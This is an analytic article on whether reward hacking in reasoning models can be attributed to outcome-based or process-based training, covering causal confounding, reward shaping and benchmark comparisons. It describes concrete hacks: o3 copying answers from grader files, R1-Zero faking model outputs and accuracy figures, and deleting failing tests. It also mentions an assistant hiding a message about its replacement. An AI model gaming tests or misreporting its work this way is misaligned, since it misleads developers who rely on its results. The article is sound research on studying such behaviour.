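# Confounds in attributing model misbehavior to process-based or outcome-based training

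## The two kinds of training, and what it means to blame one of them

Outcome-based and process-based training are two ways of scoring a language model while it learns. An outcome reward depends on the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests or an answer matches the key. A process reward depends on how good a grader judges each step to be. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, got much of their skill from outcome rewards, and several of them have cheated on tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lists reports of such behavior in OpenAI's o3, in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, at chess, in o1-preview and DeepSeek R1.

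When people compare models to find out whether outcome rewards cause cheating, the models usually differ in much more than the reward. One is more capable, comes from a different base model, or trained for longer on other tasks. Many people conclude from these comparisons that outcome rewards cause cheating and that rewarding good steps would prevent it. They may be right, but the other differences could also explain the cheating. Thaman leaves open whether reward-based training raises the rate of cheating or merely accompanies other changes, including changes in capability.

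### From base model to reward

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months to produce a base model. For text, the model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers.

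In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict a score. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning adjusts the model token by token toward a given text, while reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts it at the level of whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid.

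### One coding task, scored both ways

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and three tests check it. Here are two possible attempts, with made-up scores.

| | Sorting attempt | Lookup attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Sorts the list; returns the middle element | Copies the expected answers out of the test file; writes a function that returns them |
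| Tests passed | 2 of 3 (fails on a list of even length) | 3 of 3 |
| Outcome reward | 0 | 1 |
| Process reward, step by step | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The outcome reward favors the lookup attempt, while the process reward favors the sorting attempt only if its grader recognizes the copying as an exploit. A grader that mistook "consult the test file" for sensible preparation would reward each step of the exploit.

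The lookup attempt is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between the true objective and the proxy that training can compute. Hacking occurs when training shifts a model toward outputs that raise the proxy and lower the true objective. Some papers use the term "specification gaming" instead. Thaman keeps that term for the wider class of behavior that satisfies an objective as written but not its purpose, and uses "reward hacking" when the behavior targets the scoring mechanism itself.

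The sorting attempt contains a step-level error, meaning a wrong step in the work, but no hack. The standard measurements of step-level error come from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind comparison on grade-school arithmetic problems. Annotators looked at solutions with correct final answers and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. Such a mistake can be innocent, and a hack can contain no false statements, as in the lookup attempt. Evidence that process rewards reduce wrong steps is therefore not yet evidence that they reduce hacking. The two categories sometimes overlap. Wang and colleagues count a guessed answer justified with fabricated reasoning as a hack, and an annotator would record the same solution as a step-level error.

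Uesato and colleagues also describe the two kinds of reward model that recur in this literature, both of which give a score after every step. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns from labels that record whether the whole solution reached the right answer. A process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from human labels that record whether the steps so far are correct. An ORM can score individual steps even though it learned only from final results, which is one sign that the words "outcome" and "process" cover several separate differences.

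### What the training maximizes

Whatever the grader, most of this training starts from one objective. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, with $r$ standing for any grader's score, training looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

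The left-hand term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the responses $y$ that the model writes to tasks $x$ drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The right-hand term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the model as it stood before this stage of training. It is the average, over responses sampled from the model in training, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under that model than under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert's reason for including the penalty is that the reward is at best a proxy, and unrestrained optimization of a proxy goes wrong.

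How much $\beta$ matters is easy to see from the exact solution of the objective, which *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a task too hard for the reference model to solve honestly. Say that it hacks the tests once in 1,000 attempts, for a reward of 1, and otherwise fails, for a reward of 0. At $\beta=1$ the best model under this objective hacks about 0.27% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$ it hacks about 96% of the time. The reward and the reference model are the same in both cases. (These are invented numbers, and they describe the optimum, which a real training run may not reach.)

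Many recent training runs set $\beta$ to zero. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several reports of better performance without the penalty, while *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* cites other runs in which a well-designed penalty helped both reasoning and stability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that when $\beta$ is zero, the objective does not refer to the base model. The starting model still matters in practice because training can only reinforce responses that the model produces.

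### The question that blame has to answer

To blame the outcome reward for a model's cheating is to make a claim about a model that does not exist. How often would this same model misbehave if only the reward had been different? Write $s$ for everything settled before the reward acts, such as the starting checkpoint, the tasks, the tools, the amount of compute and the value of $\beta$. Write $Y_s(\cdot)$ for the exploit rate that results from training with a given reward, that is, the share of episodes on a common test in which the model hacks. The effect of the reward is then

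$$Y_s(\text{outcome})-Y_s(\text{process}).$$

The formula has to specify an alternative, because comparing outcome reward with process reward answers a different question from comparing it with no reinforcement learning. A large effect in the second comparison doesn't show whether process rewards would have prevented any of the misbehavior.

AI developers can copy a checkpoint, train each copy with a different reward, and repeat this with several random seeds to average out luck. This comes close to giving the same patient two treatments from the same starting state, which medical researchers can never do. But most of the evidence in this debate comes from models that differ in $s$ as well as in the reward, which introduces confounding.

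*Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) defines a confounder as a variable that causes both the exposure and the outcome under study. For trained models, this means a difference between them that affects misbehavior but does not result from the reward. A mediator is a variable that the reward changes and that in turn changes misbehavior. The usual rule is to adjust for confounders and, when estimating the reward's total effect, not to adjust for mediators.

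It may not be possible to tell from the data whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder. In Ho's example, a health survey, people who met an exercise guideline had blood sugar 1.7 units lower on the usual scale, after adjustment for age, sex and education. Adjusting for obesity as well shrinks the difference to 1.5. If exercise reduces obesity, then obesity is a mediator and 1.5 may understate the effect of exercise. If obesity makes people exercise less, it is a confounder and 1.5 is the better estimate.

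Capability can be both a confounder and a mediator when comparing the effects of rewards. If a laboratory gives outcome rewards to its strongest base model and process rewards to a weaker one, initial capability is a confounder, because the stronger model would have found more loopholes under either reward. If the models start out identical, but the outcome reward makes one a better programmer and it therefore finds that the test file is writable, the added skill is a mediator. The cheating that this skill makes possible is part of the reward's effect. A benchmark score taken after training reflects both initial capability and added skill, so adjusting for it removes some of the confounding and some of the effect, in unknown proportions. Using a score from the starting checkpoint avoids this problem.

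Much of a model's training can happen before reinforcement learning begins. Lambert reports that DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, while pretraining its base model took 2.8 million. Reinforcement learning's share of compute has grown since, but two models with different pretraining still differ in much of the training they received before any reward.

### Total effect and effect at equal capability

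Once capability counts as a mediator, "the effect of the reward" can mean two things. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy promotes clots. The total effect is the change in clots from taking the pill, including the reduction from preventing pregnancies. The direct effect is the change with pregnancy held fixed, and it may be harmful even if the total effect is not.

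For rewards, the total effect is the difference in exploit rate between the two copies of the checkpoint, including any part caused by one copy becoming more skilled. The effect at equal capability is the difference that would remain if both copies had the same stated skill level $c$. Pearl calls this a controlled direct effect.

Whether to estimate the total effect or the effect at equal capability depends on who is asking. A developer with a fixed budget who must pick a reward needs the total effect. A developer who will train until the model reaches a target score under either reward is closer to needing the effect at equal capability. So is anyone who claims that outcome rewards make models more *inclined* to cheat, since a model could also cheat more just because it got better at programming. Training copies of the same checkpoint with different rewards measures the total effect directly,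 but not the effect at equal capability, because the experimenter cannot hold a model's skill constant while changing the reward.

### Why the share due to disposition has no single value

Inclination and ability need separate measurements. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, say that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, and they define propensities as its behavioral tendencies. For hacking, this suggests splitting the exploit rate into a product:

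$$\text{exploit rate}=\text{opportunity}\times\text{propensity}.$$

Opportunity is the share of episodes in which the model can find and carry out an exploit. It depends on the model's skill and on how well the designers have secured the test. Propensity is how often the model hacks when it can.

Two hypothetical models attempt the same tasks. Model A has an opportunity of 0.20 and a propensity of 0.10, so it hacks in 2% of episodes. Model B has an opportunity of 0.70 and a propensity of 0.20, so it hacks in 14% of episodes, seven times as often. How much of this 12-percentage-point gap comes from disposition?

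| Opportunity held at | Due to propensity | Due to opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| A's level, 0.20 | 0.20 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 2 points | 10 points |
| B's level, 0.70 | 0.70 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 7 points | 5 points |

Disposition accounts for a sixth of the 12-point gap in one row and more than half in the other. Both calculations are correct. A higher propensity does more damage when there are more chances to act on it, and 5 of the 12 points exist only because propensity and the number of chances rose together. Each row assigns those 5 points to a different cause.

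Subtraction does not give the effect of opportunity. Subtracting the 2 points at A's opportunity from 12 leaves 10, but giving Model A the opportunities of Model B, with its propensity unchanged, would raise its rate by only 5 points. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* makes the general point that when cause and mediator interact, the remainder from such a subtraction has no meaningful causal interpretation.

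In the extreme case, the equal-capability effect is zero at one level of capability but not at another. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If the patient is kept off aspirin, as before treatment, the treatment does nothing. Likewise, if Model A could never find an exploit, its opportunity would be zero, and at that level no difference in propensity, however large, would explain any of the gap.

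Demographers met this problem when they compared death rates between populations of different ages. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) traces one well-known way of splitting such a difference to Kitagawa in 1955. Economists call the dependence on a reference group the index number problem, and it can change the conclusion as well as the size of the estimate. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care who had moderately raised heart rates. With women as the reference, differences in condition at admission added 2.1 points to men's mortality. With men as the reference, the figure was −0.7, which was not clearly different from zero. They recommend always reporting both directions.

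The sign can flip in this way only when there is more than one kind of exploit. Suppose that, when each exploit is possible, Model B is 10 percentage points more likely than Model A to hard-code answers and 10 points less likely to edit the test file. If A can hard-code in 20% of episodes and edit in 5%, then B's dispositions would raise the exploit rate by 1.5 points given A's opportunities. If B can hard-code in 20% and edit in 50%, the same dispositions would lower the rate by 3 points given B's opportunities.

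Model B's propensity of 0.20 is an average over all the exploits that B can carry out, including many that A cannot. Applying it to A's smaller set assumes that B is as prone to use those exploits as the rest. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, warn that current tests often conflate propensity with capability when the situations vary in difficulty. A test limited to exploits that both models can carry out avoids this problem, but it leaves out the harder exploits that only the stronger model would find.

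A similar product appears in real training runs. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against language-model judges that sometimes accept junk, such as a lone curly bracket, as a correct answer. For each of 14 junk patterns, they multiplied how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first learned the pattern with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in 6 of the 12, and in 5 the pattern learned first ranked highest on neither factor. This matches the invented example only loosely, because one factor measures the grader's weakness instead of the model's skill, and the prediction is about which exploit a model learns first. The results still show that either factor alone can be a very poor guide.

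Published reports often give only the overall exploit rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends also reporting what opportunity the model had to inspect the tests or the scoring code, and whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed. It draws no general conclusion about the effect of model size from exploit rates measured across different models, because training, prompting, architecture and tasks vary along with size. The same objection applies to inferring an effect of the reward from such comparisons.

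## What theory says changes when the reward changes

Swapping an outcome reward for a process reward can change several features of training at once. Some process rewards have the same best policy as the outcome reward they replace, where a policy is a rule, such as a language model, for choosing the next step given what has happened so far. Others have a different best policy, which may be more or less honest.

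### Four choices behind two labels

A designer who scores a model's work makes at least four choices. The score can arrive at each step or only at the end. It can depend on observed results, such as a test run, or on the grader's judgment without them. Training can credit an early step with rewards that arrive later, or credit each step only with its own score. The grader can be a program, a learned model or a person.

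| Method | Where the score falls | What it depends on | How far credit travels back | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking final answers by program | End | Observed result | To every step | Program |
| ORM scoring every step | Each step | Predicted final result | Varies with the training method | Learned model |
| PRM with credit passed back | Each step | Judged correctness of the steps so far | To every earlier step | Learned model |
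| Step approval, no credit passed back | Each step | Judged quality of the step | Nowhere | Person or learned model |

An ORM is neither clearly process-based nor clearly outcome-based. When it scores the second of five steps, there is no result yet, so the score is a prediction of the result. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORMs agreed more closely with human labels of step correctness than with the final-answer labels they were trained on, though this may hold only for their arithmetic problems. When the same team trained a model against a PRM, they passed no credit back to earlier steps. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM selected one, and the model was later trained to imitate the chosen steps.

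Other combinations exist. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), a proof-checking program grades the steps. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) scored each use of a tool after seeing what the tool returned, so their process reward depended on observed results.

Whether training reinforces cheating depends largely on how far back reward is credited. Copying answers out of a test file helps a model only when the tests later pass. If the reward comes from a final check, passing the tests reinforces the earlier copying step. Under step approval, the reward for copying depends only on how the grader judges that step, which is the idea behind training with short optimization horizons.

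### How much data each kind of feedback needs

Human grading of every step costs far more than checking answers, so theorists have asked how much a learner loses without it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the loss need not be large. Their learner has $n$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps, each labeled only with its total reward. It looks for step scores whose sums best match the recorded totals, and then trains on those fitted scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted scores $\hat r$ misjudge a policy $\pi$ by no more than a constant times

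$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate scoring rules, and $C$ measures coverage as the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data. If $C$ stays moderate, the error grows only as a power of the number of steps.

This is surprising because errors in the fitted scores could cancel. The scores might overrate the first step and underrate the second by the same amount, and their sums would still match every recorded total. But when many routes pass through one state, the same first half occurs with many different second halves, so errors that cancel on one route don't cancel on another.

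The proof assumes a fixed dataset, data that cover what the new policy will do, a set of candidate rules that includes the true one, and a total reward that equals the sum of the step rewards. Coverage is the weakest of these assumptions for language models. If the state is all the text so far, two responses that differ at one step can never reach the same state later. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then becomes a ratio between whole episodes, which can grow exponentially with length. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) places deep reasoning chains outside the theorem for this reason.

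*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) later showed that when rewards add up across $H$ steps, learning from outcome labels takes about $H$ times as many episodes as learning from step labels. A 20-step task therefore needs very roughly 20 times as many. When every step must succeed, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if a lock has 20 two-way switches and each attempt comes with a label for every switch, one attempt reveals the combination. If the label records only whether the lock opened, the paper's bound requires more than 260,000 attempts at random settings before a learner can reliably come within 1/8 of the best success rate. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studied learners that gather their own data. It found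 that outcome labels are nearly as efficient as step labels under a coverage condition, but require exponentially more data for one family of two-step problems.

None of these results compares a reliable grader with one that is easily fooled. In Jia and colleagues' theorem, the outcome label is the sum of the step labels, so both kinds of feedback describe the same reward and favor the same policy. If that reward is for passing tests and the tests have a loophole, both train the model to exploit it. The theorem addresses how many episodes a learner needs, but not what happens when the step grader penalizes something that the final check rewards.

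### When the best policy changes

Wu and colleagues address that case. For each possible next action, take the largest total of process rewards that a model could still collect after choosing it. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{process}}(h)$ be the actions with the highest such total after history $h$, and let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{outcome}}(h)$ be the actions that give the best achievable final result. Every policy that maximizes process rewards also maximizes the outcome if and only if

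$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{process}}(h)\subseteq\mathcal{A}_{\text{outcome}}(h)\quad\text{at every history } h.$$

This nearly restates the definitions, but it is useful because it draws attention to cumulative totals. A step that scores poorly on its own can still belong to the best plan. Wu and colleagues also show that the inclusion holds if process totals differ from outcome values by less than half the gap between the best action and any worse one.

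The order reverses in the following invented case. A model has three steps to make a failing program pass its tests, and the first step commits it to one of two plans.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Process total | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Reproduces the bug: 0.6 | Fixes the cause: 0.9 | Reruns the tests: 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Tamper | Opens the test file: 0.8 | Deletes the failing test: 0.1 | Reruns the tests: 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

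The outcome reward favors tampering over repair, 1.0 to 0.7, while the process reward favors repair, 2.4 to 1.8. The ordering condition therefore fails at the first step. That is desirable here, because agreeing with the outcome reward is good only to the extent that the outcome reward measures what the designer wants. If the grader mistakes the deletion for tidying up and gives it 0.8, tampering totals 2.5 under the process reward, and both rewards favor tampering.

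Reversals can also occur when every step label is correct. Suppose one policy always gets two steps right and a third wrong in a way that ruins the answer, while another gets all three right half the time and all three wrong otherwise. Summed step scores favor the first policy, 2 to 1.5, although it never succeeds and the other succeeds half the time. Emadi makes the general point that high step accuracy can coexist with a low success rate over a whole chain. A model that is 99% accurate per step completes a flawless 100-step chain only about 37% of the time.

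### Step rewards that leave the best policy alone

There is a recipe for step rewards that never reverse the order. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, called it potential-based shaping. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$, the potential, that rates how good each state looks, and adds to the original reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

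whenever the model moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much a reward one step later counts now. With $\gamma=1$, each rating enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the ratings of the first and last states. If the last state has a potential of zero, the whole episode gains exactly $-\Phi(\text{start})$, whatever the model did.

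The grader's ratings in the tampering example can serve as the potential. Suppose the starting state has a rating of 0.5 and the scores for steps 1 and 2 rate the states those steps lead to.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3, with average test reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tamper | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.5 |

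Deleting the test immediately lowers the model's reward by 0.7, and the last step adds the 0.7 back. Tampering therefore still earns 0.3 more than repair, as it does under the outcome reward alone. The last step cancels the penalty because the final potential is zero, a detail that a reader of a training report could easily miss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this is required in episodes of finite length. If the final state instead kept its rating from step 2, repair would earn 1.1 and tampering 0.6.

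*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A bonus for every step is a well-known example. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that such a bonus can favor longer episodes.

Some process rewards in current use, like shaping, leave the best policy unchanged. Developers who lack human step labels often let a model finish the task many times from a given step and record how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues proved that a reward equal to the step's *advantage*, meaning how much the step improves the expected result over the model's average choice at that point, has the same best policy as the outcome reward. Rewarding each step with the expected result instead can change the best policy. In their counterexample, the policy this reward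 favors scores at least 1/3 lower than the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. An advantage reward looks like process supervision, but it rewards any step that makes passing the tests more likely, including one that makes the test file writable.

A KL penalty does not change this conclusion. With $\gamma=1$, shaping shifts the reward of every response to a given task by the same amount, and that shift cancels through the normalizing factor $Z(x)$ in the exact solution of the penalized objective. The optimal model therefore hacks exactly as often under the shaped reward as under the outcome reward. The label "process-based" alone is not enough to predict a difference in misbehavior. We also need to know whether the grader's judgments of the steps cancel out of the total reward that training maximizes.

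Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers that had to identify a hidden target using noisy tools, each of which carried a penalty. The task is simple enough to compute the best strategy exactly. Models trained on the outcome or on a shaped process reward came closest to that strategy. Models that received credit only for each step's immediate progress behaved more like a rule that looks one step ahead. For one version of the step scores, the best policy is this one-step rule when no credit passes back to earlier steps, and the outcome-optimal strategy when all of it does. How far credit travels can therefore change which policy is best, even if the grader stays the same. Because the task contained no loophole, these results are evidence about strategy but not about cheating.

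### Different routes to the same optimum

A defender of process rewards can reply that training runs stop well short of the optimum, and that what a model learns on the way matters more than the optimum itself. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that store a value estimate for each action, shaping produces the same updates as starting from different estimates. Shaping therefore acts like a different starting model, and the starting model affects which exploits a run finds.

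In its plainest form, the usual kind of language-model training adjusts the probability of each step in proportion to the sum of the rewards that follow. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from that sum, which leaves the average update unchanged and can make it less noisy. This equivalence breaks if training leaves out some later rewards when it credits a step. In the tampering example, the deletion receives the 0.7 penalty and the refund arrives one step later, so if later rewards aren't credited to earlier steps, the deletion is penalized without being refunded. *TACO* (2026), which applies shaping to tool use, disclaims a strict guarantee for the related reason that its training method rescales rewards within groups of attempts.

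The standard guarantee may not hold if the grader keeps learning during the run. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy, while *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that it still holds. Both can be right, because the terms still cancel if the rating subtracted on leaving a state equals the one added on entering it, but not if the grader has re-rated the state in between.

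The reply is most persuasive for long tasks. A model that gets every step right maximizes both the number of correct steps and the chance of a flawless episode. But Emadi calculates that at 95% accuracy over 100 steps, the all-or-nothing reward pushes the model toward this only about 0.6% as strongly as the step reward. If this model also happened to find a working exploit in 1% of its attempts, an outcome reward would at first reinforce the exploit more often than the honest solution, which the model completes in only about 0.6% of attempts. A step reward would reinforce honest work from the start if its grader recognized the exploit, but models have learned to game step graders too.

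An outcome reward can also provide little signal about exploits set up many steps before the end of a task. In Emadi's model, each step weakens the signal about earlier ones. If 90% of the signal survives each step, a million outcome labels can evaluate steps up to about 110 steps before the end; if 70% survives, the limit is about 32. Outcome training would then struggle to credit early steps in a long task, whether they are honest or set up a hack.

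## Comparisons of released models

Researchers outside AI companies can rarely observe training, but they can give released models the same tasks and count how often each one cheats. They have no control over how developers trained the models.

The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* gives two explanations for the rise in cheating that came with reasoning models. Reinforcement learning may have taught models to persist, to try approaches that are unlikely to work and to think about how graders score them, and it may have directly rewarded hacks wherever the grader had flaws. Alternatively, newer models may be able to carry out exploits that were too hard for earlier ones. The essay suggests comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from, such as DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Two studies from May 2026 made similar comparisons.

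Before then, the evidence consisted mostly of reports on single models. In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The report described a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the running scoring software for the correct answer and returned it. METR found hacks in 0.7% of a pre-release o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Hacks were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 hacked at some point in every run.

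METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, and adds that harder tasks or different surrounding software may also have contributed. The model was the same in both cases, so exploit rates can differ 43-fold with no difference in the training reward. METR also noticed hacking in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more than earlier models, but it had not measured the overall frequency across models.

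### Thirteen models on one benchmark

In Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, a model gets a command line, Python and a folder of files, and has 15 minutes to finish a task. The tasks involve building a data pipeline, searching server logs, speeding up a program or reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each of these four task families has six steps, which models attempt separately or in chains. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct answer, and the benchmark uses fixed rules to check the log of the model's actions for exploits. The prompt doesn't mention evaluation or monitoring.

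One task requires extracting certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. In one run, o3 listed the directory, found an index file meant for the grader, and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. In another task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the script that checks submissions, found that the script never loads the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

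| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, harder variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
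| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The five models with the highest exploit rates are the five that Thaman classes as "RL-reasoning" models, meaning that long reinforcement learning dominated their later training and they reason in writing before they act. Skill at the tasks predicts exploit rates much less well, with a correlation of only about 0.26 between the share of tasks solved and the standard exploit rate across the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solve almost the same share of tasks, but Opus 4.5 never hacked on the standard tasks, while o3 did in 11.8% of episodes. Capability alone therefore can't explain the ranking, although it could explain part of the gap between any two models.

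### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Most of the 13 models differ from one another in almost everything. Thaman's strongest evidence is a comparison between two models that share their architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6% of episodes (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero hacked in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Thaman describes V3 as "SFT-focused" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) and R1-Zero as trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. He calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after pretraining.

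The label "SFT-focused" is loose because, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on 1.5 million examples and then used reinforcement learning. Programs scored the responses they could check, by comparing mathematical answers with the correct ones and running test cases on programming problems. These scores are outcome rewards. A learned reward model scored other responses, such as creative writing.

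DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3 on reasoning examples generated by an internal version of R1 and filtered for quality. V3 therefore received outcome rewards and imitated a model trained on them, yet it hacked in only 0.6% of episodes. The presence of outcome rewards alone doesn't explain R1-Zero's higher rate.

R1-Zero's training was narrower and probably much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning with 512 responses each, about 5.3 million scored responses. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed a simple format. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep R1-Zero close to its starting point.

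R1-Zero also wasn't trained to follow instructions. On IFEval, which measures whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a required format, V3 scores 86.1 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, while R1-Zero scores 46.6 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Thaman counts skipping a required step or faking its output as an exploit, and such shortcuts are one of R1-Zero's two dominant kinds of exploit. A model that is bad at following instructions might skip steps even if its training hadn't taught it to seek a high score. Some of the 13.3-point gap may therefore come from R1-Zero's lack of instruction training.

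Thaman also points out that R1-Zero hacked more than V3 in all four task families. This adds less than it seems to, because the family rates given for V3 can't be plain shares of episodes at the sample size the design implies. The stated design implies about 275 scored observations per model, which fits the reported confidence intervals, and so about 70 per family. A single exploit would be 1.4% of a family's observations, but V3's family rates range from 0.4% to 0.8%. The overall gap, roughly 2 episodes for V3 against 38 for R1-Zero, doesn't depend on the family rates.

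### Four pairs of models before and after reasoning training

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses eight settings, most of which take little skill to exploit. Five involve no coding. A customer-service agent can avoid sending angry customers the link for rating its work, and a sales agent can reach its quota by logging a sale that breaks the rules. An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant. Two multiple-choice settings offer a high score for a wrong or harmful answer. The three coding settings are a data-entry task with one empty input file, for which a model can invent an entry, and two sets of programming problems in which one of the tests is wrong.

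They ran these settings on four pairs of models: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. In every pair, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited more often. The relative increase was 32% for OLMo, 56% for DeepSeek, and larger for the other two, up to 170%, or 2.7 times the other model's rate.

DeepSeek trained both R1 and V3 from the same base model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe the later model in each pair as trained from the earlier one, which is not quite right for this pair. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that after two stages of training, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, then fine-tuned the original base model on them. A last round of reinforcement learning used program checks for mathematics, code and logic, and learned reward models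 for general requests. R1 did not go through V3's reinforcement learning, nor did V3 go through any of the stages that made R1.

QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B seem closer to a true before-and-after comparison. TechTalks' *Alibaba’s QwQ-32B reasoning model matches DeepSeek-R1, outperforms OpenAI o1-mini* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team started from Qwen-2.5-32B and trained it with outcome-based rewards. However, the reinforcement learning added new tasks and more compute as well as the reward.

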